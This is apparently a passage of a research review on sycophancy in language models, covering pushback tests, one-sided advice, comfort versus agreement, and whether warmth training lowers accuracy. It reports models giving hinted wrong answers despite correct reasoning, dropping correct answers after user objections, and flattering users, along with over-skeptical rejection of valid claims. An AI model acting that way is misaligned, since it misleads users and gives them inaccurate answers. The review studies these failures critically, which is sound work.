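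One reason for such a reversal is that a model must take in a hint before it can yield to it. In an invented example, a weak model yields to half the hints it takes in and a strong model to a tenth. On hard problems, the weak model takes in only 4 per cent of the hints and the strong model 80 per cent, so their sycophancy rates are 0.04 × 0.5 = 2 per cent and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent. On easy problems, the weak model takes in 60 per cent of the hints and the strong model all of them, so the rates are 30 and 10 per cent. The weak model is always five times as likely to yield to a hint it takes in, but on hard problems it appears less sycophantic. The same thing could have happened with the smallest models in *Safetywashing*.

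Chang proposes more specifically that yielding requires a model to construct a plausible path from its reasoning to the wrong answer, which weak models can't do on hard problems. The records of GPT-5.1's reasoning don't fit this very well. In the eight failures, it worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hinted number anyway. In one example, it counted 15 integers whose square is below 50, rejected the user's 7, and then answered 7 with no plausible path from its reasoning to that answer.

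The comparison is also mainly between two models, with GPT-4o as an intermediate model in some of the tests. The figures for the easier set are uncertain, since the paper's main results for GPT-3.5 on it are 68 per cent with one prompt and 87 per cent with another. The reversal is a good reason to test models on problems of different difficulty, but it can't establish a trend across models.

### When the user pushes back

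Many tests measure sycophancy by how often a model changes a correct answer after the user disagrees. Yao and colleagues point out that this rate mixes two things, how firmly the model held its answer and how far the user's claim moved it. They measure both in log-odds, using the probabilities that a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. The user's option can win only if

push ≥ initial lead,

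where the lead is how far the model's own answer was ahead of the user's, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes.

A model with a lead of 1 changes its answer if the user's claim reduces that lead by 1.5. The claim can have twice that effect on a model with a lead of 4, reducing it by 3, and the model will still keep its answer. More capable models are probably more confident in the answers they know, so they can change their answers less often without giving the user's claims any less weight.

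Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims placed in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected, whereas every version with further training gave in more often. These models all have about seven or eight billion parameters, so the results don't show the effect of greater capability. But if deference to claims and giving in to objections come from different stages of training, there is no reason to expect both to change with capability in the same way.

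Another problem with counting every change of answer as sycophancy is that some changes are corrections. The overall rate in SycEval, for example, includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on 400 questions about mathematics and medicine. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, the test flagged 40 answers, 21 of which had changed from wrong to right. A weaker model has more wrong answers to correct, so a rate like this can make it look more sycophantic than it is.

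The opposite error is to reward a model for rejecting everything. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), Chang found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60 per cent of valid claims about associations. A test containing only false claims would have made the model look independent, because it would not have measured these mistaken rejections.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) concludes that more capable models move further towards the user's position over several turns, but the evidence is weak. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the main condition, the user then contradicted each answer and asked the model to reconsider. The sycophancy score was the share of all reviews on which a model gave up a correct answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 18 per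 cent, against 13 per cent for GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering.

But o3 also had more correct answers to lose. It gave up about 24 per cent of the reviews it had judged correctly at first, compared with about 23 per cent for GPT-4.1. In the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning model gave up fewer correct answers than the other model. Over all three pairs, the average was 17.3 per cent for the reasoning models and 21.5 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156).

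Jittham also reports a correlation of −0.16 (p = 0.77) between truth-bias, a model's initial tendency to call reviews genuine, and the share of correct answers it gave up. This is sometimes misread as a correlation between capability and sycophancy. With only six models, the result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction, and Jittham calls it inconclusive.

The truth-bias figures illustrate how a ceiling hides change. GPT-4.1 called 92.5 per cent of the reviews genuine before any pushback and 96.5 per cent afterwards, a rise of 4 points. DeepSeek V3 rose by 15 points, from 52.5 to 67.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 could have risen by only 7.5 points, so its smaller rise does not show that it was more stable. It rose by over half of the maximum possible, while V3 rose by about a third.

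The ceiling is a poor explanation of GPT-4.1's low sycophancy score, though. The user always argued for the opposite of the model's answer, so the user mostly told GPT-4.1 that the reviews were fake, and it had plenty of room to switch. The study's figures are also inconsistent. On average, models went from right to wrong on 19.4 per cent of reviews and from wrong to right on 6.1 per cent. With only two possible answers, accuracy should have fallen by 13.3 points, but the study reports a fall of 6.3.

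### One-sided advice

Advice can also be sycophantic if it favors what the user already wants to do, even if every statement in it is true. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* by counting the arguments for and against the user's initial leaning. A higher share of supporting arguments means more sycophancy. In addition to the two models in their main experiment, they tested 102 others by sending each the same 60 opening messages, which covered 30 decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away.

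All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but the trend since 2024 has not been significant (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.766). Conlon and Schwardmann compared the models by release date, not by a capability score. Still, capability has risen a lot since 2024. If it strongly affected this kind of sycophancy, a trend should have appeared, unless developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy cancelled out the effect.

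In a smaller check that avoids the problem of release dates, Conlon and Schwardmann ran each of three models at its lowest and highest settings for reasoning before an answer. The share of supporting arguments changed by only a few points, in no consistent direction, though extra reasoning is only one part of capability.

The method may understate differences between models. When an AI judge found no arguments on either side, as it did in 26.9 per cent of cases, Conlon and Schwardmann entered a share of 50 per cent, which pulls all models towards the middle. One-sided advice also need not polarise people. In their experiment with 1,500 participants, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect largely disappeared with a more sycophantic version, which participants liked slightly less.

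### Comfort without agreement

A model can console users without accepting what they believe. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) therefore propose three conditions for sycophancy. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model must move towards it, and the move must make the reply less truthful, critical or complete. Warmth and empathy alone don't meet the third condition, but praise or reassurance can if it misleads the user or replaces a needed correction.

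*FIGS* similarly scores unwarranted agreement and failures of warranted comfort separately. In one example, a team lead frustrated by a colleague's missed deadline suspects, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. A model fails on sycophancy if it accepts the accusation, and on comfort, which Pulipaka and colleagues call calibrated validation, if it explains the lack of evidence but ignores the user's frustration. It also fails on comfort if it invents feelings the user never mentioned or overrides the user's decisions.

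The benchmark has 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for comfort. In each, a language model plays a user who sends five messages and adapts to the replies, and an AI judge then scores the whole conversation. Both measures are failure rates. Of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so tests with a single question would miss them.

With an ordinary system prompt, sycophancy failure rates among the eight models ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok also failed on comfort in 26.4 per cent of scenarios, while the other seven models did so in at most 5.5 per cent. A model can have a relatively low sycophancy rate without being cold, since GPT-6 Astra's rate was close to Grok's, at 27.4 per cent, and it failed on comfort in only 0.9 per cent of scenarios. All eight models changed their position when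 the user supplied good evidence, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain the lower sycophancy rates.

Pulipaka and colleagues then told the eight models to prioritise accuracy. Sycophancy failures fell in every model, by between 24.3 and 57.0 percentage points, but comfort failures rose in every model, and in five of them the rise was too large to attribute to chance. Gemini's sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, while its comfort failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. About half of the comfort failures under this prompt were severe, which usually means the model could have written the reply without knowing anything about the person.

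Pulipaka and colleagues tried a third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, on four models. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, and no model failed to offer comfort in more than two of 110 scenarios. They had adjusted the prompt to do well on their own criteria, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the results show that a model can become less sycophantic without becoming colder. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than this one did.

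The accuracy prompt lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate by 57 points, more than the 38-point gap between the most and least sycophantic of the eight models. A developer's choice of default instructions could therefore outweigh a sizeable effect of capability. The choice of scenarios also probably made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight, look worse relative to the others, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which that model failed.

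Other benchmarks do not separate comfort from agreement. The validation score in ELEPHANT (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. To test the effect of this, Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna answer the same 50 requests for advice in six styles. They told it to reach the conclusion that the evidence supported in five of the styles, and to flatter the user and agree regardless in the sixth. The table gives the share of replies that each method flagged as sycophantic.

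| Style of reply | ELEPHANT validation score | *FIGS* judge |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, supported conclusion | 94% | 6% |
| Cold, supported conclusion | 8% | 10% |
| Direct advice | 18% | 10% |
| Gentle suggestions | 52% | 0% |
| Working within the user's goal | 42% | 10% |
| Flattery and agreement | 100% | 82% |

The validation score hardly distinguishes a warm, sound reply from flattery. ELEPHANT has two other scores, for indirect language and for accepting the user's framing, but the framing score flagged at least 70 per cent of the replies in every style. The surest way to do well on all three scores is to reply coldly. When Luna answered 200 other requests with blunt orders and no sympathy, the validation score flagged only 2.5 per cent of the replies, while the *FIGS* judge failed 56.5 per cent of them for lack of comfort. Pulipaka and colleagues claim only that the features ELEPHANT detects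 can't show whether the comfort was warranted, not that they are the wrong features to detect.

A score of this kind has a correlation with warmth built into it. Let A be unwarranted agreement, V validation of the user's feelings and F general friendliness, all unrelated and with variance 1:

- sycophancy score = A + V
- warmth score = V + F

V takes the place of the rater's general impression in the halo formula. With v = 1, the scores correlate at 0.50 even though warm models in this example are no more likely to accept false claims. The same problem could affect any finding that warmer models are more sycophantic, though Ibrahim and colleagues' narrower measure of sycophancy avoids it.

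The same overlap can create a correlation between sycophancy and capability. Suppose capability correlates at 0.6 with validation and not at all with unwarranted agreement. Because the sycophancy score has variance 2, capability will correlate with it at 0.6/√2 = 0.42. More capable models would then seem more sycophantic only because they were better at acknowledging how people feel. If they were colder than other models, they would seem less sycophantic, even if they gave unwarranted agreement just as often.

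## Does making a model warmer make it less accurate?

In several experiments, researchers made language models warmer and then checked whether they became less accurate. The models often became less accurate when answering questions in ordinary conversation, especially if the user was sad or mistaken, but their scores on exam-style tests mostly stayed the same. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy comes from warmth and how much from the extra training that produced it.

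### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies. The conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection donated by users, and were divided equally among factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and other matters. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound more caring and informal without changing the meaning or the facts.

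Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They compared each original model with a version trained on two passes through the conversations, because warmth scores rose little after the second pass. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

Both versions answered 500 questions from each of three sets, covering general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), and 125 questions about conspiracy theories. The models replied in free text, as they would to a user, and GPT-4o marked the replies against an answer key. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. A regression that allowed for differences between models and question sets put the average increase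 at 7.43 points. This is a considerable increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives examples of the errors. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, the warm GPT-4o said how special it was that the user felt comfortable sharing, named World War II, and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

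Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When users said they were sad, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

In the preprint's regression, the warm models' error rate was 10.98 points higher than the originals' when users suggested a wrong answer and 7.60 points higher when they didn't. The suggestion therefore accounts for about 3.4 points of the larger gap, so only part of that gap is additional sycophancy.

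### Where "10 to 30" fits in

According to the abstract, warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher. The average of 7.43 is below that range, and the figures for sad and mistaken users are near its lower end. Neither version of the paper explains how the range was calculated, but the preprint lists the increase in errors for each model. The table shows some of these increases in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

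| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Across all combinations of model, personal remark and belief, the gap ranges from 0.25 to 27.54 points. It is at least 10 points in just over a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, it is always below 10. The range "10 to 30" therefore describes the worse cases rather than the typical one, although gaps on single question sets may well reach 30 points.

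The effect of sadness also varies by model. It greatly widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The average of 11.9 points is therefore a poor predictor of what sadness would do to a sixth model.

### Length, exams and refusals

Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference accounts for only about half a point. With length included in the regression, the effect of warmth was 6.99 points.

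Warmth training also had little effect on most exam scores. On MMLU, Llama-8B fell from 63.8 to 55.2 per cent and GPT-4o from 84.3 to 82.2, while the other three models stayed level or improved slightly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model lost more than about three points. Most of the warm models had therefore kept their knowledge and reasoning ability but used them less reliably in conversation. A researcher who measured capability only with MMLU would conclude that warmth training barely reduces it.

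The study's handling of refusals may exaggerate the loss of accuracy for the two Llama models. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the scoring, except on conspiracy theories, where refusing counted as correct. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version refused only 50. If all the warm version's additional answers were wrong, they alone would raise its error rate on medicine by about four percentage points. The original Llama-8B refused about as often, but the other three models rarely did.

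### Training on cold replies

To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced these by removing the warmth from the warm replies. This makes the comparison more useful, because any facts lost in the warm rewriting would be missing from the cold replies too.

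The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 per cent of the conditions. In the preprint, the cold Qwen-32B stayed within about 1.3 points of the original whatever the user said, and the cold Llama-70B improved by 4 to 8 points.

However, the control did not include cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, the model that lost the most accuracy on plain questions. The cold GPT-4o was also trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one because its training was otherwise unstable, so the two versions differ in more than tone.

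### Asking for warmth in the prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked the same three models for warmth in the system prompt, without any training. The accuracy losses were smaller and less consistent than with training. In the preprint, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points of accuracy on plain questions, while Llama-70B gained 4.4. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen-32B lost 9.3 points and Llama-70B gained half a point.

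A model can therefore become warmer without becoming less accurate, at least on these questions. Fine-tuning on the warm replies lowered Llama-70B's accuracy by 4.8 points on the plain questions where the warm prompt raised it, so the effect on accuracy also depends on how the researcher makes the model warmer.

### A control with no change of tone

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem is the training data. Fine-tuning on long, casual conversations, whatever their tone, may make a model worse at short factual questions because it moves the model away from the kind of task it is then tested on. The paper calls this distribution shift.

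One reply in the 2025 preprint looks like an example. When asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for a mix-up earlier in the conversation, though there had been none, thanked the user for pointing it out, and gave the wrong name. The model seems to have learned from conversations in which users correct ChatGPT, and then to have behaved as if it were in one.

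Shi and colleagues followed the same procedure with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and three models of about eight billion parameters. They trained each model on three versions of the data. The control version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and the second made every reply warm. The third, adaptive version used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one when the user was wrong, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for personal problems.

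The table compares the control with the warm version. Accuracy is the average change, in percentage points, across seven tests covering mathematics, logic, code, misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine. Empathy is the change in GPT-4o's rating of replies to counselling questions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, original tone | Accuracy, warm | Empathy, original tone | Empathy, warm |
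|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.9 | −2.4 | −0.22 | +0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 | −7.7 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −10.6 | −6.7 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

Across the three models, training on the original replies lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 points, and training on warm replies lowered it by 5.6. So the warm models were much more empathetic than the controls and, on average, no less accurate. For these models and tests, distribution shift explains the whole loss of accuracy.

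The control replies were ChatGPT's own and the warm ones were rewrites, so if rewriting improved the replies in other ways, it could hide a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The adaptive version, which chose the tone by subject, is a fairer comparison because its replies were also rewrites. It lowered scores by 5.2 points on average, and making every reply warm lowered them by only 0.4 points more. With 500 questions in some of the tests, chance alone can move a single score by about four points, so a 0.4-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

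### What the two controls rule out

The cold control and the control with no change of tone answer different questions. Let D be the change in accuracy from training on the conversations in their original tone, w the further change from making the replies warm, and c the further change from making them cold. Compared with the original model, accuracy then changes by

- D for the model trained on the original tone
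- D + w for the warm model
- D + c for the cold model.

Shi and colleagues measured D and D + w, so subtracting one from the other gives w, the effect of warmth by itself, which is about +1.4 points on average. Ibrahim and colleagues measured D + w and D + c, so the same subtraction gives only w − c, the difference between warm and cold training.

The cold control rules out that these conversations make a model less accurate whatever their style. They might still do some damage that a cold style offsets, which is plausible because brief, direct replies suit quiz questions.

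In the preprint, accuracy on plain questions changed by −4.8 points in the warm Llama-70B and +7.1 in the cold one. If warmth did no harm, D would be −4.8 and coldness would have to add 11.9 points. For Qwen-32B, the changes were −9.7 and −1.2, so coldness would have to add 8.5 points. Those are large gains from a change of style, and in Qwen-32B the gain would also have to cancel a 9.7-point loss almost exactly. It is more likely that warmth itself caused part of the loss in these two models, but measuring how much would require a version trained on the original replies.

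### Do the studies conflict?

The two studies conflict less than the title of the reply suggests. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both groups trained, and neither found that warmth noticeably reduced its accuracy on plain questions. Its errors rose by a quarter of a point in the earlier study, and in the later one its warm version was slightly more accurate than the control. Its 8.6-point drop on MMLU after warmth training also fits the general damage that Shi and colleagues describe. Their explanation is most convincing for small models, and the cold control covers only larger ones.

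Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily. They used 15,870 conversations once each, while Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,617 twice, so each model was trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats. The learning rate was also twice the one used for the earlier study's open models. More training can erode more of a model's existing abilities. DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after training on the original replies, a far larger drop than any model had on that test in the earlier study. DeepSeek-R1 had been trained to reason at length before answering, and training on ordinary ChatGPT replies may have reversed this.

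The tests differ in format as well. Most of those in Shi and colleagues' later study require only a multiple-choice option or a final answer, which leaves little room for a warm manner to affect the content. Ibrahim and colleagues found most of the accuracy losses in free-text replies and hardly any on exams, so Shi and colleagues may have looked mainly where the losses are smallest. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the models wrote out their reasoning on one of Shi and colleagues' medical tests, and warm training lowered accuracy there by at most two points more than training on the original tone did.

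The sycophancy results don't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues used 900 multiple-choice questions on philosophy, politics and language research, in which the user describes themselves and states an opinion. Before any training, Llama chose the user's answer 96.3 per cent of the time, Qwen3 93.6 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 95.7 per cent. After warm training, the rates were 96.4, 95.6 and 97.0 per cent. The rates started so high that none could have risen by 11 points, and they would look almost the same whether warmth had a strong effect or none. The questions also concern opinions, whereas the earlier study tested whether models accepted false claims.

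### Evidence from prompts

Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, from one that forbade emotional language to the warm prompt from the earlier study. Because they changed only the prompt, distribution shift from fine-tuning can't explain any difference in results between prompts.

GPT-4o-mini's score on GSM8K fell with each warmer prompt, from 0.915 to 0.896, 0.878, 0.861 and 0.846. The test has 1,319 problems, so the total fall is too large to attribute to chance. Its general knowledge score fell from 0.732 to 0.620 with the warmest prompt, but the marking required an exact match, so correct answers in different words could have been marked wrong. The same prompt raised its coding score from 0.687 to 0.839.

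Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent with the warm prompt. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. The same model scored 77.1 per cent in the earlier study, so its starting score here was unusually low, and the rise looks more like a partial recovery than a benefit of warmth.

The prompt also lowered Llama's accuracy by 16 points on misconceptions, 12 on MedQA and 22 on the written medical test. These are some of the largest losses in either study, and the paper that reports them defends empathy. Other long prompts did not reduce accuracy in this way. One instructed the model to be warm where it suited the situation but never to agree with a false claim. With this prompt, Llama was somewhat more empathetic than with the neutral one and scored about six points higher on both misconceptions and MedQA. Pulipaka and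 colleagues had a similar result with their prompt for accuracy and proportionate warmth. The loss of accuracy seems to come from asking for warmth everywhere without saying what should take priority.

### Training on matching tasks

Shi and colleagues then tried to remove the distribution shift by training on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, many of them from the same datasets. GPT-4o wrote the replies, either all in a warm tone or in a tone that suited the task. On the same seven accuracy tests, the warm models scored an average of 0.7 points below the originals, compared with 5.6 points below after the ShareGPT training.

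This is weaker evidence than it seems that warmth doesn't reduce accuracy. Training on mathematics and medical questions should raise scores on those tests, which could hide a loss of accuracy from warmth, and there was no version with a neutral tone throughout for comparison. There was also less than a third as much training as with ShareGPT. Above all, the models didn't become much warmer. Their empathy ratings rose by 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1, and fell by 0.39 for Qwen3.

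Honesty fell more than accuracy. The MASK test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked neutrally. After the warm training, scores fell from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen3 and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1. The versions trained on the same user messages but with a varied tone scored higher, at 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62. Some of that advantage must come from their practice in correcting users firmly. Even so, the warm models' lower honesty in this comparison is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues expected.

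### Emotional users in EmoFact

Shi and colleagues created EmoFact to test whether emotional messages reduce accuracy. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten of their datasets, which produced 13,312 variants. They tested Llama and DeepSeek-R1 on these before and after the training on matching tasks.

When emotion was added to the messages, the warm versions' scores did not consistently fall more than the originals', as they should have if warmth made models worse at answering upset users. On the written medical test, the original Llama fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis services instead of answering, while the warm version fell from 0.53 to 0.49. Emotional messages also raised honesty scores in all six versions.

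The position of the added emotional sentence mattered a great deal. The original Llama scored 0.42 on the written medical questions when that sentence came first and 0.17 when it came last. A model that has just read a plea for help may respond to it instead of answering the question, which fails the test but is not always a bad reply.

EmoFact doesn't reproduce the earlier finding about sadness, but it isn't a close replication. Its warm models were hardly warmer than the originals, and most of its questions again required a short answer in a fixed format.

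### Rewarding models for how users feel

Fine-tuning on rewritten replies teaches a model to imitate a style. Rewarding a model for its effect on the person it is talking to is closer to the definition of warmth as an effect on users. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated users. In each of its 2,222 scenarios, a language model simulates a user who needs comfort, puts pressure on the model, has lost trust in it after a mistake, or is meeting it for the first time. After every reply, the simulator updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. Their final values determine the score, which is 100 for a good outcome, 0 for no change and −100 for a breakdown.

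Zhu and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and the more successful ones become more likely. They rewarded the final outcome and gave extra credit to replies that improved the user's state more than the average reply in that conversation. Qwen3-8B's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 and Qwen3-32B's from +3.4 to +28.7. Both models also improved with a simulator not used in their training.

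Most capability scores stayed close to where they had started.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before and after | Qwen3-32B before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.0, 67.9 | 73.3, 69.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 59.1, 58.3 | 65.5, 65.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 86.0, 87.8 | 89.0, 89.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.4, 90.1 | 89.9, 89.1 |

Scores fell most on AIME, but the test has only 30 problems, so a drop of 3.7 points is about one problem. A model can evidently gain a lot of emotional skill without losing much capability. The training method may have helped limit the loss, since it penalized the model for drifting too far from the original.

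But these are exam-style tests, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found little change on such tests. Zhu and colleagues based the reward on the simulated user's feelings, not on whether the replies were true, and did not test whether the trained models would correct a sad user's mistake. A smaller experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some reason to test this. They used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic, and its empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its GSM8K score did not change, but its general knowledge and honesty scores each fell by about six points. This was a single training run, so the falls may not be typical.

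### Giving a model a personality

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used prompts to change broader personality traits. They covered the Big Five, the standard traits in personality research (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The prompts described the model with lists of adjectives, such as "extremely messy" and "extremely irresponsible" for low conscientiousness. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire shifted as intended.

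Agreeableness is close to warmth, and so is extraversion, which includes friendliness. Raising extraversion lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.6 points in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama-4 and 9.4 in Llama-3, but had little effect on MMLU. This matches the pattern in the warmth-training study, but extraversion also includes boldness and high spirits, so friendliness may not be the cause of the drop.

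A prompt that asked Llama-4 to be neither high nor low in agreeableness raised its TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points and lowered its MMLU score by 0.9. If the model was fairly agreeable to begin with, as chat models usually are, making it less agreeable helped it avoid repeating popular falsehoods. But low agreeableness doesn't generally make models behave better. When Fitz and colleagues combined it with low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, scores on a test of everyday morality fell by 26.4 points in the GPT model and 22.0 in Llama-3-70B, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3. Because the three traits were changed together, we can't tell which of them lowered the scores.

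Low conscientiousness was the only trait that substantially lowered MMLU scores. This drop does not show a loss of capability, because a model told to be extremely careless and lazy may give wrong answers to fit the role, and Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at playing roles. Similarly, a model prompted to be warm may agree with a sad user because it is playing the supportive friend its instructions describe, even though it would give the right answer under another prompt. Fitz and colleagues also warn that they used only one form of prompt and that small changes in wording can have large effects.

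### From one model to many

Suppose that warmth costs every model 7.43 points of accuracy in conversation. The correlation across models still depends on which models developers make warm. The five original models in the warmth-training study differ widely on plain questions, from 71 to 92 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. If developers had a large group of models with this spread and tossed a coin to decide whether to make each one warmer, the correlation between warmth and accuracy would be

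−(7.43/2) / √(7.7² + (7.43/2)²) ≈ −0.43.

Developers don't choose at random which models to make warmer. If the models they chose had been 7.43 points more accurate than the rest before warmth training, the correlation between warmth and accuracy would be zero. With a larger lead it would be positive, even though the training made every model less accurate. Such a lead is easy to imagine, since GPT-4o was 21 points ahead of Llama-8B before any warmth training.

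The choice of capability test matters too. Warmth training hardly changed most models' MMLU scores, so if MMLU were the measure, the coin toss would produce a correlation near zero. The experiments give no reason to expect a negative correlation between warmth and exam scores, even if warm models make more mistakes in conversation. They also make it unlikely that warmth raises exam scores, so a positive correlation would need another explanation, such as the developers' budgets or the raters' impressions.

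Capability might also make models warmer, but these experiments can't test this because they changed warmth and measured accuracy, rather than changing capability and measuring warmth. The closest case is the control in which Shi and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's original replies. Accuracy and empathy ratings fell together in all three models, as they should if both depend on the same capacity. But the models had also learned to imitate ChatGPT's older replies, which may have been less empathetic than the models' own.

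## Do human raters mix up warmth and competence?

Human raters do mix up warmth and competence. The error can push the two ratings up together or push them apart, depending partly on how researchers ask their questions. It can also affect the models, because developers train them on people's preferences.

### Halo and compensation

The halo effect makes ratings of different qualities rise together. Psychologists have also documented the opposite error, called the compensation effect. When raters compare two people, groups or chatbots, they may see the more competent one as less warm and the warmer one as less competent.

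Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt (2019), in *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, review evidence that people can rate a group as more competent but less warm than another, or the reverse. In one study, French and Belgian participants agreed that the French were more competent and the Belgians warmer, and Swiss participants saw the same difference. Experiments with invented groups make it less likely that such ratings simply reflect real differences. Participants read about behaviour that made one group look either warmer or more competent, while the information about the other quality favoured neither group. They still rated the group that looked better on the first quality as worse on the second.

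Judd and colleagues then showed that a small change in procedure can reverse the correlation. People rated 50 photographs of neutral faces from 1 to 7 for warmth and for intelligence, a stand-in for competence. In the first study, 68 people rated all the faces on one quality, then all of them on the other. In the second, 33 people rated each face on both qualities before seeing the next.

A correlation in such data can have three sources. Some raters give higher scores than others, some faces get higher scores from everyone, and some raters especially like or dislike a particular face. The table gives approximate correlations for each source, calculated from the regression slopes in the paper.

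| Source of the correlation | One quality at a time | Both qualities for each face |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' average scores | +0.55 | +0.96 |
| Faces' average scores | +0.39 | −0.37 |
| A rater's particular view of a face | +0.21 | −0.05 |

In both studies, raters who gave generous scores on one quality also gave them on the other. But the faces that seemed more intelligent also seemed warmer in the first study and colder in the second. Judd and colleagues suggest that the results differed because people who rate one quality at a time judge how good each face looks compared with the others, while people who rate both together judge whether a face is more intelligent than warm or the reverse. When all the ratings from the second study were pooled, the slope between warmth and intelligence was close to zero because the positive relationship across raters and the negative relationship across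 faces cancelled out.

The second study was small, and Judd and colleagues didn't assign people to the two procedures at random, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Photographs also reveal almost nothing about intelligence or warmth, and raters who have a long conversation to judge from may rely less on such assumptions.

Even so, two reasonable studies of the same chatbots could produce opposite correlations. If each participant uses only one chatbot and rates it on both qualities, a good general impression will probably raise both ratings, and differences in generosity between participants will add to the correlation. If participants instead compare two chatbots side by side, they may call one warmer and the other more competent. Showing the chatbots one after another doesn't necessarily prevent this, since it also happened in the second face study, where people saw one face at a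 time.

The table's row for the faces' averages is the relevant one for a between-model correlation. More raters would have made those averages more precise but would not have changed the sign in either study.

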